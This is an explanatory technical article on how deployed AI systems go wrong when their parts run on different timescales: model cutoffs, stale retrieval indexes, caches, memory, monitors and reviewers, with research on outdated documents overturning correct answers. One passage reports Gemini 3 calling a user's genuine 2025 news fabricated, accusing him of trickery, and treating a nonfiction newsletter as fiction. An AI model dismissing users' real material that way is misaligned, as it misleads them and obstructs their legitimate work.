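# Timescale mismatch in deployed AI systems: models, retrieval, monitors and human reviewers

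## The parts of a deployed AI system and how fast each one changes

Timescale mismatch is a fault in AI systems with several parts. It occurs when the parts change or respond at different speeds, so that one part passes on information that another has already superseded. A customer can then get a wrong answer even though every part works as designed. In a typical deployed system, a language model writes text using documents from a search index, a second program checks the text, and a person decides the difficult cases. Training fixed the model's knowledge months ago, while a nightly job rebuilds the index. The checking program responds in milliseconds but applies rules that may not have been revised for months, and the person takes minutes or days to respond.

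Engineers call a system made of such parts a compound AI system. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) reviewed 150 incident reports and found that in 51% of them the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. Timing explains only some of the 150 incidents, but the most common single failure, at 10.7%, was a search index that no longer matched its documents or the model that encodes them. The sample draws heavily on a few open-source projects and a small number of companies, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

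Practitioners sometimes describe the problem as a set of clocks. tianpan.co's *The Three Clocks Problem* has one for real time, one that stopped at the model's training cutoff, and one for the last refresh of the index. A deployed system has more than three, because caches, memories, monitors and reviewers each run on their own schedule.

### What each part receives and passes on

For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that answers customers' questions and pays refunds of up to £100 on its own. A member of staff handles larger refunds. The return period on the shop's policy page is 30 days.

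The model receives text, including the customer's message, the shop's instructions and any documents the other parts supply, and produces either a reply or a request to a tool, here the one that pays refunds. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text, calls such models "frozen snapshots of world knowledge". A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists a cutoff of May 2026, a release on 24 July 2026 and a retirement no earlier than 24 July 2027, so the model's knowledge was about two months old on its first day and will be at least fourteen months old on its last. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists two dates, May 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one, 30 April 2026. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. In *Stealth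 Model Swap*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a moderator acknowledged that GPT-5.5 might report a cutoff of June 2024 when the documentation listed 1 December 2025.

A retrieval index is the searchable copy of the shop's documents. An indexing program cuts the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the system computes its embedding too and passes the closest passages to the model. Pan, in *The Vector Index Has a Staleness SLO Nobody Set*, compares the index to a database replica, a copy that lags behind the original. Pan says database engineers measure this lag, but most teams never measure it for their index. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that a plain embedding search takes about 2.1 seconds, and that methods in which a language model re-ranks or verifies the results take 16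 to 18 seconds.

A cache stores finished answers and returns one when a similar question arrives, which cuts both waiting time and the load on the systems behind it. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) reports that a cached answer takes 5 milliseconds, while searching the web, fetching the pages and writing a new one often takes more than three seconds. The usual safeguard against stale answers is an expiry time after which the system discards the entry, as described in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024).

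Agent memory holds notes from earlier conversations and supplies them to later ones. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* documents two designs. The current one saves notes during the chat, while the legacy one rewrites a summary every 24 hours. The current design records new information sooner, but when a user deletes a chat, its notes stay until the user deletes them separately. The legacy summary drops information from a deleted chat within a day. Memory can also hold an old value and its replacement side by side, a problem that a tidy document collection may not have. *StaleBench* (2026) tests which of the two a search returns.

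A monitor is an automated check on the model's inputs, outputs, internal activations or actions. It receives a copy of this data and passes on a verdict. With a blocking monitor, the system waits for the verdict before it shows the output or takes the action, which slows the response. The output checks in Paul and Nandy's test system added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request. An asynchronous monitor works while the system carries on, so its verdict may come after the system has shown the output or taken the action.

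Human reviewers approve or refuse cases that a monitor flags or a rule escalates, such as refunds above £100. They work from written guidelines and what they remember of the last briefing, so their knowledge is also current only up to a certain date.

### Response latency and update interval

"Slow" can refer to a part's response latency or its update interval. Response latency is the time the part takes to answer a request. The update interval is the time between changes to its information or behavior. Neither predicts the other. A monitor can return a verdict in a tenth of a second using a rule that is a year out of date. A human reviewer can start applying a new memo within a minute of reading it but take days to reach a particular case.

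| Part | Response latency | Update interval | Origin of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | About 4 seconds for a reply of 200 tokens | Months; at least a year between release and retirement for Claude Opus 5 | Latency worked out from the writing speed given below; retirement date from Anthropic |
| Retrieval index | About 2 seconds; 16–18 seconds with a language model in the search | 5 minutes to 24 hours on a schedule | *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*; Microsoft |
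| Cache | 5 milliseconds | Minutes to hours, until expiry | Latency from Mansoor and colleagues; interval illustrative |
| Agent memory | About 2 seconds, if it uses the same kind of search | During the chat, or every 24 hours | *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*; Anthropic |
| Monitor | About 120 milliseconds for output checks | Hours for a setting, weeks to months for retraining | Latency from Paul and Nandy; intervals illustrative |
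| Human reviewer | Minutes to days | Days to weeks, from one briefing to the next | Illustrative |

The model's latency is based on a speed of 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A token is a word or part of one, and any reasoning before the reply adds to that time. The interval for the index is the range that Microsoft allows for scheduled indexing in its search service, and whoever runs the system can choose a value within it. Only the company that trains a model can make its cutoff later.

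### One change, several arrival times

On a Monday at 09:00 the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. To keep the example definite, the new limit applies to every refund that the shop pays from that minute on. The policy page changes at once. The rest of the system follows at these times, all of them invented for the example:

| Part | When the 14-day rule arrives | Why then |
|---|---|---|
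| Monitor | Monday 11:00 | An engineer edits the limit by hand |
| Reviewers | Monday 15:00 | They read the memo at the change of shift |
| Retrieval index | Tuesday 04:00 | The nightly job copies the documents at 02:00 and needs two hours to process them |
| Cache | Tuesday, up to 10:00 | Answers written just before 04:00 expire after six hours |
| Agent memory | No fixed time | A note such as "told customer: 30 days" stays until something replaces it |
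| Model | Months later, if at all | Any trace of the old policy page in the training data stays there |

The age of a copy is the time since it was copied from its source. A copy is stale if the source has changed since then. An old copy need not be stale. If the shop has not moved, a year-old copy of its postal address in the index is still correct. The research literature does not use the word "age" consistently. In *The Age of Gossip in Networks* (2021), the "version age" of a copy stays at zero as long as the copy matches the source, however long ago it was made, so version age measures staleness rather than age as defined here.

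Recent copies can also conflict. Suppose the model and the monitor in a better-equipped shop both read the live policy page, the model at 08:58 and the monitor at 09:02. At 09:05 the model offers a refund that the monitor refuses, because the policy changed between the two readings. The copies are only seven and three minutes old, which would satisfy almost any freshness rule. This is one form of version mismatch, in which two parts use versions that were not made to work together, however recent each may be.

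### The arithmetic of age and staleness

Suppose a program copies the documents every T hours and takes D hours to process each copy before it can be used. Each copy is D hours old when it goes into use and D + T hours old when the next one replaces it. Its age rises steadily in between, so the average is D + T/2. For the shop's index, with T = 24 and D = 2, age runs from 2 to 26 hours and averages 14.

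A graph of age against time has a sawtooth shape. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of the theory developed around such graphs in communications engineering, describes them in general form. *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018) states that when an update is delivered, age falls to the time the update spent in transit rather than to zero.

Indexing doesn't always run on schedule. If a run in Microsoft's service is still going when the next is due, the service skips the next one. In Microsoft's example, the schedule is hourly and the 09:00 run takes 70 minutes. The service skips the 10:00 run and starts the next at 11:00, so the copy from 09:00 stays in use for about an hour longer than the formula allows. A cache adds more delay, because the passages behind an answer may already be old when the answer is stored. If cached answers expire after six hours, the shop's customers could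 read text that is 32 hours old.

How often is a copy of a given age wrong? Assume that a fact changes at random moments, at an average rate r. The chance that no change falls within a span of length a is then e^(−ra), and so a copy of age a is stale with probability 1 − e^(−ra). Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived this for local copies of web pages and checked the model of random change against more than four months of data from 270 websites. (Their "age" also stays at zero until the source changes.) Averaging over a whole refresh cycle, and adding the processing delay, gives the share of time during which the copy in use is stale:

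1 − e^(−rD) × (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If a fact changes every 30 days on average, the simple formula gives a staleness probability of 1 − e^(−14/720), or about 1.9%, at the mean age of 14 hours. The longer formula gives the same result to one decimal place. The result is close to 14/720 because each change leaves the index wrong for 14 hours on average and changes come about 720 hours apart. So if every answer depends on one such fact and customers write at all hours, about 1.9% of answers are stale. If an answer depends on five independent facts of this kind, the chance that at least one is stale is about 9%.

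The 1.9% figure, about one answer in fifty, is an average, and the shop's errors come in clusters. Before 09:00 on Monday, no answer about the refund period is stale. For the next 19 hours, until 04:00 on Tuesday, every such answer that relies on the index is stale, and then weeks may pass without a mistake. Companies also usually change their rules on Monday mornings and on the first of the month rather than at random. The formula is useful for comparing refresh schedules, but it is poor at predicting errors on any particular day.

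How often the copy is stale also depends heavily on the rate of change, r. Mansoor and colleagues compared web pages with earlier snapshots and estimated a half-life for each type of question, the time after which half the pages have changed. The half-life was 16 days for company and policy facts, 15 hours for financial facts and news, and 3 hours for prices and live scores. At those rates, the shop's nightly copy would be stale 2.5%, 45% and 89% of the time. These percentages are too high because the study counted any change to a page's main text. A small language model reviewed 396 of the changes and judged that only 34.3% affected the answer. Even pages for "timeless" questions, on history and definitions, had a half-life of 22 days, which must reflect routine web editing more than changes in the facts.

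A team with a running system can count stale results instead of estimating them. Pan suggests storing each document's last-modified date next to its embedding and counting the live queries that return a passage older than its document's latest edit.

The same formula applies to the model itself, but the ages are much larger. Claude Opus 5's knowledge will be at least fourteen months old when the model is retired. At fourteen months, even a fact left to training that changes only once in five years on average has about a 21% probability of being stale.

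### Four failures

The simplest case is a stale fact. At 14:00 on Monday, a customer asks whether she can return a kettle she bought 20 days ago. The index's copy of the policy page is 12 hours old, well within its normal range, but the page changed five hours ago. The assistant therefore offers her a refund that the shop no longer gives.

She accepts, but the monitor has enforced the 14-day limit since 11:00, so it blocks the payment, and she receives a written offer and a refusal a few seconds apart. This version mismatch involves a stale version, but a mismatch can also occur without a stale document. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a scheduled job rebuilt an index with a different embedding model while incoming questions still went through the old one. The two models' embeddings were not comparable, so rebuilding the index more often with the same settings would not have helped.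 The average similarity score between questions and retrieved passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search still returned its usual number of passages, and the generator wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

A decision can go wrong even if the information was right when the system read it. At 08:40 on Monday, a second customer asks to return a £140 coffee machine, also after 20 days. The assistant correctly finds him eligible and sends the refund for approval. A reviewer who has not seen the memo approves it at 09:30, and the money goes out. The decision has outlived its basis, and the 50 minutes between reading the rule and acting on it are the check-to-use gap. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) adds this gap to the age of the evidence at the time of the decision. The probability that the fact still holds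 when the system acts is e^(−r × total), where r is the rate at which the fact changes. Fresher evidence does not shorten the gap. If a fact changes on average once every 30 days, a decision that waits three days for approval has a 9.5% chance of resting on a fact that has since changed, even if the evidence was perfectly fresh. Whether the coffee machine refund is an error depends on the rule's validity period, the span of time during which it applies. If the shop had applied the new limit only to requests made after 09:00, the refund would have been correct, and the system would have needed to record the time of the request to determine that.

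A late intervention is a correct verdict that arrives after the action has taken effect. At 10:15 on Monday, while the monitor still has the old limit, the assistant pays a £60 refund on a 25-day-old order. At 16:00 a reviewer who has now read the memo checks the day's payments and marks this one as a breach. The reviewer is right and the guidelines are current, but the money left almost six hours earlier, so the shop can only ask for it back or write it off. An asynchronous monitor that had the new limit from 09:00 could also have been too late, if it took a minute to reach a verdict and the payment took a second.

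## When a retrieved document and the model's training come from different dates

The customer with the kettle received a wrong answer because the assistant repeated an outdated page. The model had no knowledge to check the page against, since a small shop's refund policy hardly appears in its training data. It usually does have relevant knowledge on questions of medicine, law or programming, and the retrieved text may be older or newer than what it learned. The model may then follow an outdated document when it would have answered correctly without it, or rely on outdated training when the document is current.

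Training adjusts a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model assigns high probabilities to the words that actually follow in its training texts. The model has no stored copy of those texts to consult. If thousands of them recommend beta-blockers after a heart attack, the weights make "yes" more likely when the model is asked whether to prescribe them. The model also draws on earlier words, including the prompt, through a mechanism called attention as it computes the next word. A retrieved sentence that advises against beta-blockers therefore raises the probability of "no". Both influences feed into the same calculation, and the model usually writes the most probable word. The calculation has no separate place for the date of either source, and the model processes a date in the prompt like any other text.

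Researchers call this clash a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes attempts to locate it inside the network. In 2023 Yu and colleagues found that some attention heads promote the text in the prompt while others promote what the model learned in training. In 2025 Li and colleagues found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head does not reliably make a model use retrieved documents.

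*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) links a model's resistance to a conflicting document with how often the old fact appeared in its training data and how consistently the texts stated it. Frequency matters more for facts that change over time, so a famous old rule should be harder to displace than an obscure one. The right outcome also depends on the task. A question that begins "Based on this document" calls for the document's answer even if the document is wrong.

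### Knowledge cutoffs in practice

A model can give an outdated answer even when the fact changed before its training cutoff. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on facts such as who holds a position. In some cases the weights contained the newer fact and the researchers could elicit it, but the model gave the older one. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of those cases. A developer can easily add the date to every prompt. Finding the affected questions in advance is harder, and the study's detector did little better than chance.

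*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) compared twelve models on medical advice that changed long ago and medical advice that changed close to or after their training. The models scored between 88% and 100% on 33 older changes. On 87 recent changes, scores ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

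Retrieval is supposed to supply what a model's training is too old to include, but it can do so only if the system searches. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Wired asked a version of ChatGPT with a September 2024 cutoff about the capture, and it replied that this had not happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when journalism researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the capture, it searched the web and answered correctly. The model had probably not been retrained in between, so CJR attributes the first answer to the software that decides when to search. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also failed on the question, but Claude and Google did not.

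Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question, and their makers don't disclose how the chatbots decide when to search. If the decision relies on the model's own knowledge, a question about an event after the training cutoff can look like one that needs no search, because the model has no record of the event.

### When training prevails over a current document

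Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy first tried Google's Gemini 3 in 2025 without web access. The model's training data ended in 2024. When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it replied that they were fabricated and that he was trying to trick it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. It accepted the date once it could search.

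Other users saw a less obvious form of the same error. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong forum post, describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The model's reasoning treated the events as "a purely fictional scenario". A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether this was a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or false claims in text the model reads. That is a guess, but a model trained to discount strange claims in its prompt could plausibly discount strange news too.

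*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this error is in programming, where software libraries regularly rename, remove or alter functions. The researchers collected 270 Python library changes released after December 2023 and gave them to eleven models trained before then. When the prompt contained only a short description of the change, 25.4% of the programs ignored it, and only 42.6% of the rest ran. With the full documentation added, the share of programs that used the change rose to 92.9%, and 66.4% of those ran. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the 66.4% to about 74%.

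Much of this failure is ordinary bad programming. For example, a model that calls the new function with an invented parameter has read the update but misunderstood it. The clearest signs of old training are programs that use only the old function or leave out the required change. With full documentation, reasoning and self-checking, about 114 of 2,970 programs (4%) did one of these. The problem was much larger when models were given the short description, which is probably closer to what a retrieval system delivers when it passes on a fragment of a page. Functions that kept their name but changed their parameters gave the most trouble, perhaps because the old way of calling them still looks almost right. All the models have training cutoffs in 2023, so the rates may be lower today.

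*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) compares how correct and incorrect documents affect models' answers to the same health questions, using 920 pairs of web documents that give opposite answers. The documents in a pair differ in correctness, but not necessarily in date. GPT-4o answered 77.5% of the questions correctly with no document. Adding the correct document raised its accuracy to 97.5% but did not eliminate errors, while adding the incorrect one instead lowered accuracy to 64.5%, 13 points below the score with no document. With both documents in the prompt, accuracy was 94.5% when the correct one came first and 81.1% when it came second. Smaller models' results were less consistent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.9% with no document but only 70.0% with the correct one, so a long text can make a weak model less accurate whatever it contains.

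### When an outdated document overturns a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues studied documents that were once correct. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source replaced one answer with another: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. For each reversal, they provide a question, the old and new answers, and a document supporting each answer.

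The researchers first ask a model each question without a document and keep the questions it gets right. They then ask those questions again with the outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share the model now gets wrong. The term usually refers to text planted by an attacker, but these documents are genuine. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document. With an outdated document and an instruction to follow it, the model got 58 of those 64 wrong, a rate of 91%.

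Telling the model to follow the document has a large effect. When the prompt gave only the document's year and recommendation before asking a medical question, 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's became wrong. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt added "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". In each model, the instruction turned 19 more answers wrong and none right. Without the instruction, describing the document as the "most current" one also raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%. That label made no clear difference for Llama, and it made none for either model when the instruction was present.

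A developer might reasonably write such an instruction to stop old training from prevailing over new documents, and it does that. When Ahmed and colleagues substituted the current document, six models corrected 97–100% of the medical answers they had got wrong on their own, and no correct answer turned wrong. But the researchers report this only for prompts with the instruction. Before removing it, a developer would need to know how many of those corrections would remain with neutral wording.

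The table gives the poisoning rates by subject. For the four open-weight models, the prompt included the instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
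| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

Ahmed and colleagues do not state which wording GPT-5.5 received. Their supplement gives one instructed wording for all the behavioural tests, so the 74 of 83 probably belongs with the other instructed rates and should not be compared with the neutral 30% and 37%. Whichever wording was used, GPT-5.5 could answer nearly all the medical questions correctly but abandoned most of those answers after reading one outdated sentence. Among the open-weight models, the large Qwen and Llama models did worse in medicine than the small ones.

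For the medical items, the researchers gave the models each document's date and the current date, then asked whether the document was still current. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated documents "uncertain" and only one "superseded". Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. The labels also had little connection with the answers. In a separate prompt, Llama failed on 35 of 53 questions it could answer unaided, although it had labelled all of those documents superseded.

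### The same document on two dates

In these experiments, the current and outdated documents recommend different things, so their contents might explain part of the difference. Ahmed and colleagues therefore picked 50 reversals where an official source establishes when the old rule stopped applying. The model sees the same old document twice, once with the current date set before the change and once with it set after. The question and the two answer options stay the same. A model that takes account of the date should choose the old answer first and the new one second.

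This test gives the second measure, the applicability gap, which is the share of old answers while the document is valid minus the share after it has lapsed. A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. The researchers ran the test with dates alone, then added a sentence or small table stating when the document stops applying.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
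|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, the two large models made 6 and 7 of the 50 switches. When the end date was stated, Qwen made all 50 with both the sentence and the table, and Llama made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a validity rule but don't reliably infer one from ordinary dates. The dates-only version of the test is arguably unfair, because a document from 2015 contains no sign that its advice lapsed in 2022. A model can only work that out if it learned in training when the rule changed, and in that case it hardly needs the document. The explicit version supplies the end date, so the model only has to compare two dates, which large models can do. The test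 therefore shows more about the effect of missing information than about the models' judgement.

### Following the date through the network

The same researchers also examined how the current date influences the answer. For each large model, they took up to 20 items on which it had switched correctly, ran both versions of the prompt, and copied the model's internal state at the position of the current date from one run into the other. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. A shift of one logit multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7.

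Inserting the earlier date's state into the later prompt moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.1 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.8 in Llama-3.1-70B, nearly the entire difference between the two prompts. The same operation at the document's own date, which is the same in both prompts, moved it by at most 0.04. Because these swaps are made in the network's first layer, they do little more than change the date in the prompt, so the size of the effect mainly confirms that the method works.

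The date starts to affect the answer only in the later layers, and at first it gets there mainly through attention. The same attention heads also help the models compare ordinary dates and check numbers against a threshold. The models therefore seem to handle expiry with a general ability to compare things, which fits their success once the prompt gives them two dates to compare. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly, so it may not apply when they write free-text answers.

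None of this has produced a fix inside the model. After an outdated document had overturned Qwen2.5-7B's answer, the researchers tried adding a "current answer" direction to the model's internal state. This restored at most 2 of 14 medical answers, no better than adding random directions of the same size.

### Putting newer documents first

A system can also try to keep outdated text out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders the search results before the model sees them. It takes the four closest matches and scores each one:

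score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions replacing an earlier version

Similarity compares the embeddings of the question and the document. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones.

With accurate dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. In law, the rate fell from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. In medicine, it fell from 61% to 56% and from 62% to 53%, respectively. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. This is a real improvement for a rule that needs no extra model, but more than half the answers were still wrong. In an earlier, simpler trial, a recency rule reduced the number of poisoned answers to zero, from 16 of 66 for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for Claude,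 but the researchers do not treat that result as a realistic estimate.

The formula may partly explain why the gain is modest. In an index that covers 30 years, a document from 2026 has a recency score only 0.1 higher than one from 2023. After weighting, that adds 0.05 points, which the older document offsets if its similarity score is 0.1 higher. Two versions from the same year receive the same recency score, so if a shop changes its policy twice a year, the recency score would often fail to distinguish the old policy from the new one.

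These results also depend on the documents having correct dates. Without dates, three of the four rates improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse, but none of these changes was significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four subjects, which is worse than no re-ranking. Wrong dates are common enough to matter. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which AI agents forecast events from replayed news, reports that the filters of search services such as Brave failed to restrict results to articles before a given day. This was partly because publishers had updated old articles with later information, leaving some text newer than the article's date.

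### Several documents in the prompt

The rates that Ahmed and colleagues report do not apply directly to current products. Their poisoning prompts contain a single document, often just one sentence giving a year and a recommendation, while a real system usually gives the model several longer passages. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. The samples outside medicine are small, especially for GPT-5.5. A language model graded the free-text answers, and its grades matched the final human labels in 92.5% of a sample of 200.

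Newer models given more evidence do better, at least when the retrieved documents are merely old. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks. The best system, GPT-5.4, correctly answered 48.6% of them without web search and 70.1% with it.

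To find the cause of each failure, the researchers checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then ran the model again with only that evidence and, if it succeeded, once more with the other search results added. A model that failed only in the last run had been distracted by the other results. For the two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, distraction was the main problem, ahead of failed searches. Of the errors that the researchers found in the answer keys, 76% came from answers that had changed since someone wrote them down.

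They then fixed the documents for each question and varied the unhelpful ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the correct evidence and 64.6% with outdated documents added, a net loss of about one correct answer in eleven. This is far below the rates that Ahmed and colleagues found, probably mainly because the current document was also in the prompt. With two dated documents, a model can at least use the dates to identify the newer one. Dates clearly influenced the models, since accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the timestamps of the correct and outdated documents.

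Choosing the newest document works only when that document is right. Adding recent pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world, lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score to 55.6%. Old pages with fresh dates and invented claims lowered it to 43.1%, and to 34.0% when the researchers hid the web addresses. Re-ranking by meaning and date improved on plain answering in only 3 of 12 combinations of model and document set. When a reasoning model judged each document first, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 43.1% to 57.6% on the set with visible addresses, but GLM-4.7-Flash's fell from 34.8% to 19.8%. Against outdated documents alone, this step slightly lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score.

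An outdated passage can also reinforce outdated training. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agent memory notes using prompts that contained both the old and the new version of a fact. Replacing an unrelated note with the obsolete one, while keeping the total length the same, made both tested models less accurate, and every newly wrong answer gave the old value. The obsolete values often matched common knowledge, while the updates were invented, so training and the old note supported the same wrong answer. Real rule changes create the same combination, because the training data and any leftover copies of the old rule both predate the change.

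### Writing the end date into the text

A large model can choose correctly when it is given the current time and a passage that states its end date, such as "The refund period is 30 days for refunds paid before Monday 09:00". This is the strongest result in this research and the easiest to apply. Small models are not reliable enough, since neither small model scored above 0.42 with the end date stated. A shop that uses a small model should have ordinary code compare the dates and remove expired passages before they reach the model.

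People usually write a rule before anyone has set its end date. When the nightly job copied the shop's policy page, the page did not mention that the 30-day limit was about to end, so no prompt wording could have prevented the kettle answer. The shop could have prevented it by adding the Monday deadline to its page on the previous Friday, because the nightly copy would then have included the deadline all weekend.

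## Keeping search indexes, caches and agent memory up to date

A shop cannot always announce a rule before it takes effect. When it can't, every copy of the rule that the assistant reads has to be updated as quickly as possible. To update the search index, the system detects the edited page, splits it into passages, computes an embedding for each, deletes the old passages and makes the new ones searchable. Answer caches and agent memory must then be updated separately.

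### Detecting the change

Pan's *The Vector Index Whose Source Updates Never Reached the Embeddings* describes an assistant that quoted a policy four months after the company had dropped it. One team had written a job that embedded each new document. Another team later made documents editable and notified the website and the other systems it knew about whenever a document changed, but it didn't notify the index. The tests still passed because their questions came from the same old snapshot as the index.

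There are three common ways to pick up edits to documents. A scheduled rebuild copies and embeds every document again, changed or not. A change feed sends the indexing program an event whenever someone creates, edits or deletes a document. A hash comparison also runs on a schedule, but it embeds only the documents whose content hash has changed since the previous run. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it is practically certain to change if the text does.

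| Method | Delay | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly rebuild | Up to a day plus processing; 19 hours for the shop's Monday edit | Grows with the whole collection | Every edit until the next run |
| Hash comparison | Up to the time between checks, plus processing | Reads everything but embeds only changes | Edits between checks; deletions, if it looks only at documents that still exist |
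| Change feed | Usually seconds or minutes | Grows with the number of edits, plus upkeep of the feed | Lost events; edits from before the feed existed |

In Pan's example, 100 of a million documents change each day, but a nightly rebuild embeds all million. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes an assistant at a scientific facility that compares hashes once a day, so the amount of re-indexing depends on how many documents changed that day. With less to re-index, a team can check more often. If the shop compared hashes every hour and took five minutes to process a changed page, an edit would reach the index after 35 minutes on average. With one change every 30 days, the index would be stale about 0.08% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the nightly job.

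A change feed is faster still, but it loses events when a program crashes or a connection drops. Pan therefore recommends running a regular hash comparison alongside it and sending any document that differs through the same queue. He also suggests testing the index after an edit with a query whose answer depends on the new wording, and alerting an engineer if the old wording comes back.

No method in the table detects when a rule lapses but its text stays the same. A page that says "30 days until Monday, 14 days after that" has the same hash on Sunday and on Tuesday, so the system has to check the dates separately.

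### Splitting and embedding the text

Most systems embed passages rather than whole documents, so the amount of re-embedding after an edit depends on how many passages the edit alters. If an indexing program cuts a page every 304 tokens and someone adds ten words near the top, every later cut shifts, and all the later passages must be embedded again even though nobody edited that text. A program that cuts at paragraph breaks usually avoids this.

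Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, measured how much text had to be re-embedded across 120 pairs of successive Wikipedia revisions. They reused an embedding only if the passage was byte-for-byte identical. After an edit that changed 0.13% of one English article, 49% of the text had to be re-embedded when it was split into fixed-length windows, and 8% when it was split by paragraph. On average, fixed-length windows required re-embedding 57% of an English article and 68% of a Chinese one, while splitting by paragraph required 38% and 56%. A third method, which chooses where to split based on patterns in the nearby words, required 43% and 54% but failed on four Chinese articles.

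The methods found the evidence for test questions about equally often, with average differences below two percentage points, so splitting by paragraph saves work with little apparent loss in retrieval. The saving is smaller than that reported for some designs, though. *LiveVectorLake* (2026) reports that hash comparison leaves 10–15% of content to re-embed. Its documents may have had smaller or more local edits than Wikipedia's, so a team would need to measure this share on its own documents.

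A hash also does not show whether a change matters to the search. *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?* (2026) treats this as a separate decision for source code, where a limited budget may not allow re-embedding after every edit. Skipping re-embedding is safe only if the system still updates the stored text. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" hardly moves a passage's embedding, so the old embedding would still find the right passage, but the model would read the wrong number if the stored text had not been updated.

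### Deleting the old text

Old passages can survive an apparently successful update. Suppose the policy page used to fill six passages and now fills five. A program that overwrites passages by number replaces the first five and leaves the sixth, which may contain an exception that the shop has withdrawn. The program should delete every passage with that page's identifier before adding the new ones, or mark the new ones as current and search only those. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) uses such a mark, which keeps earlier revisions available without mixing them into ordinary results.

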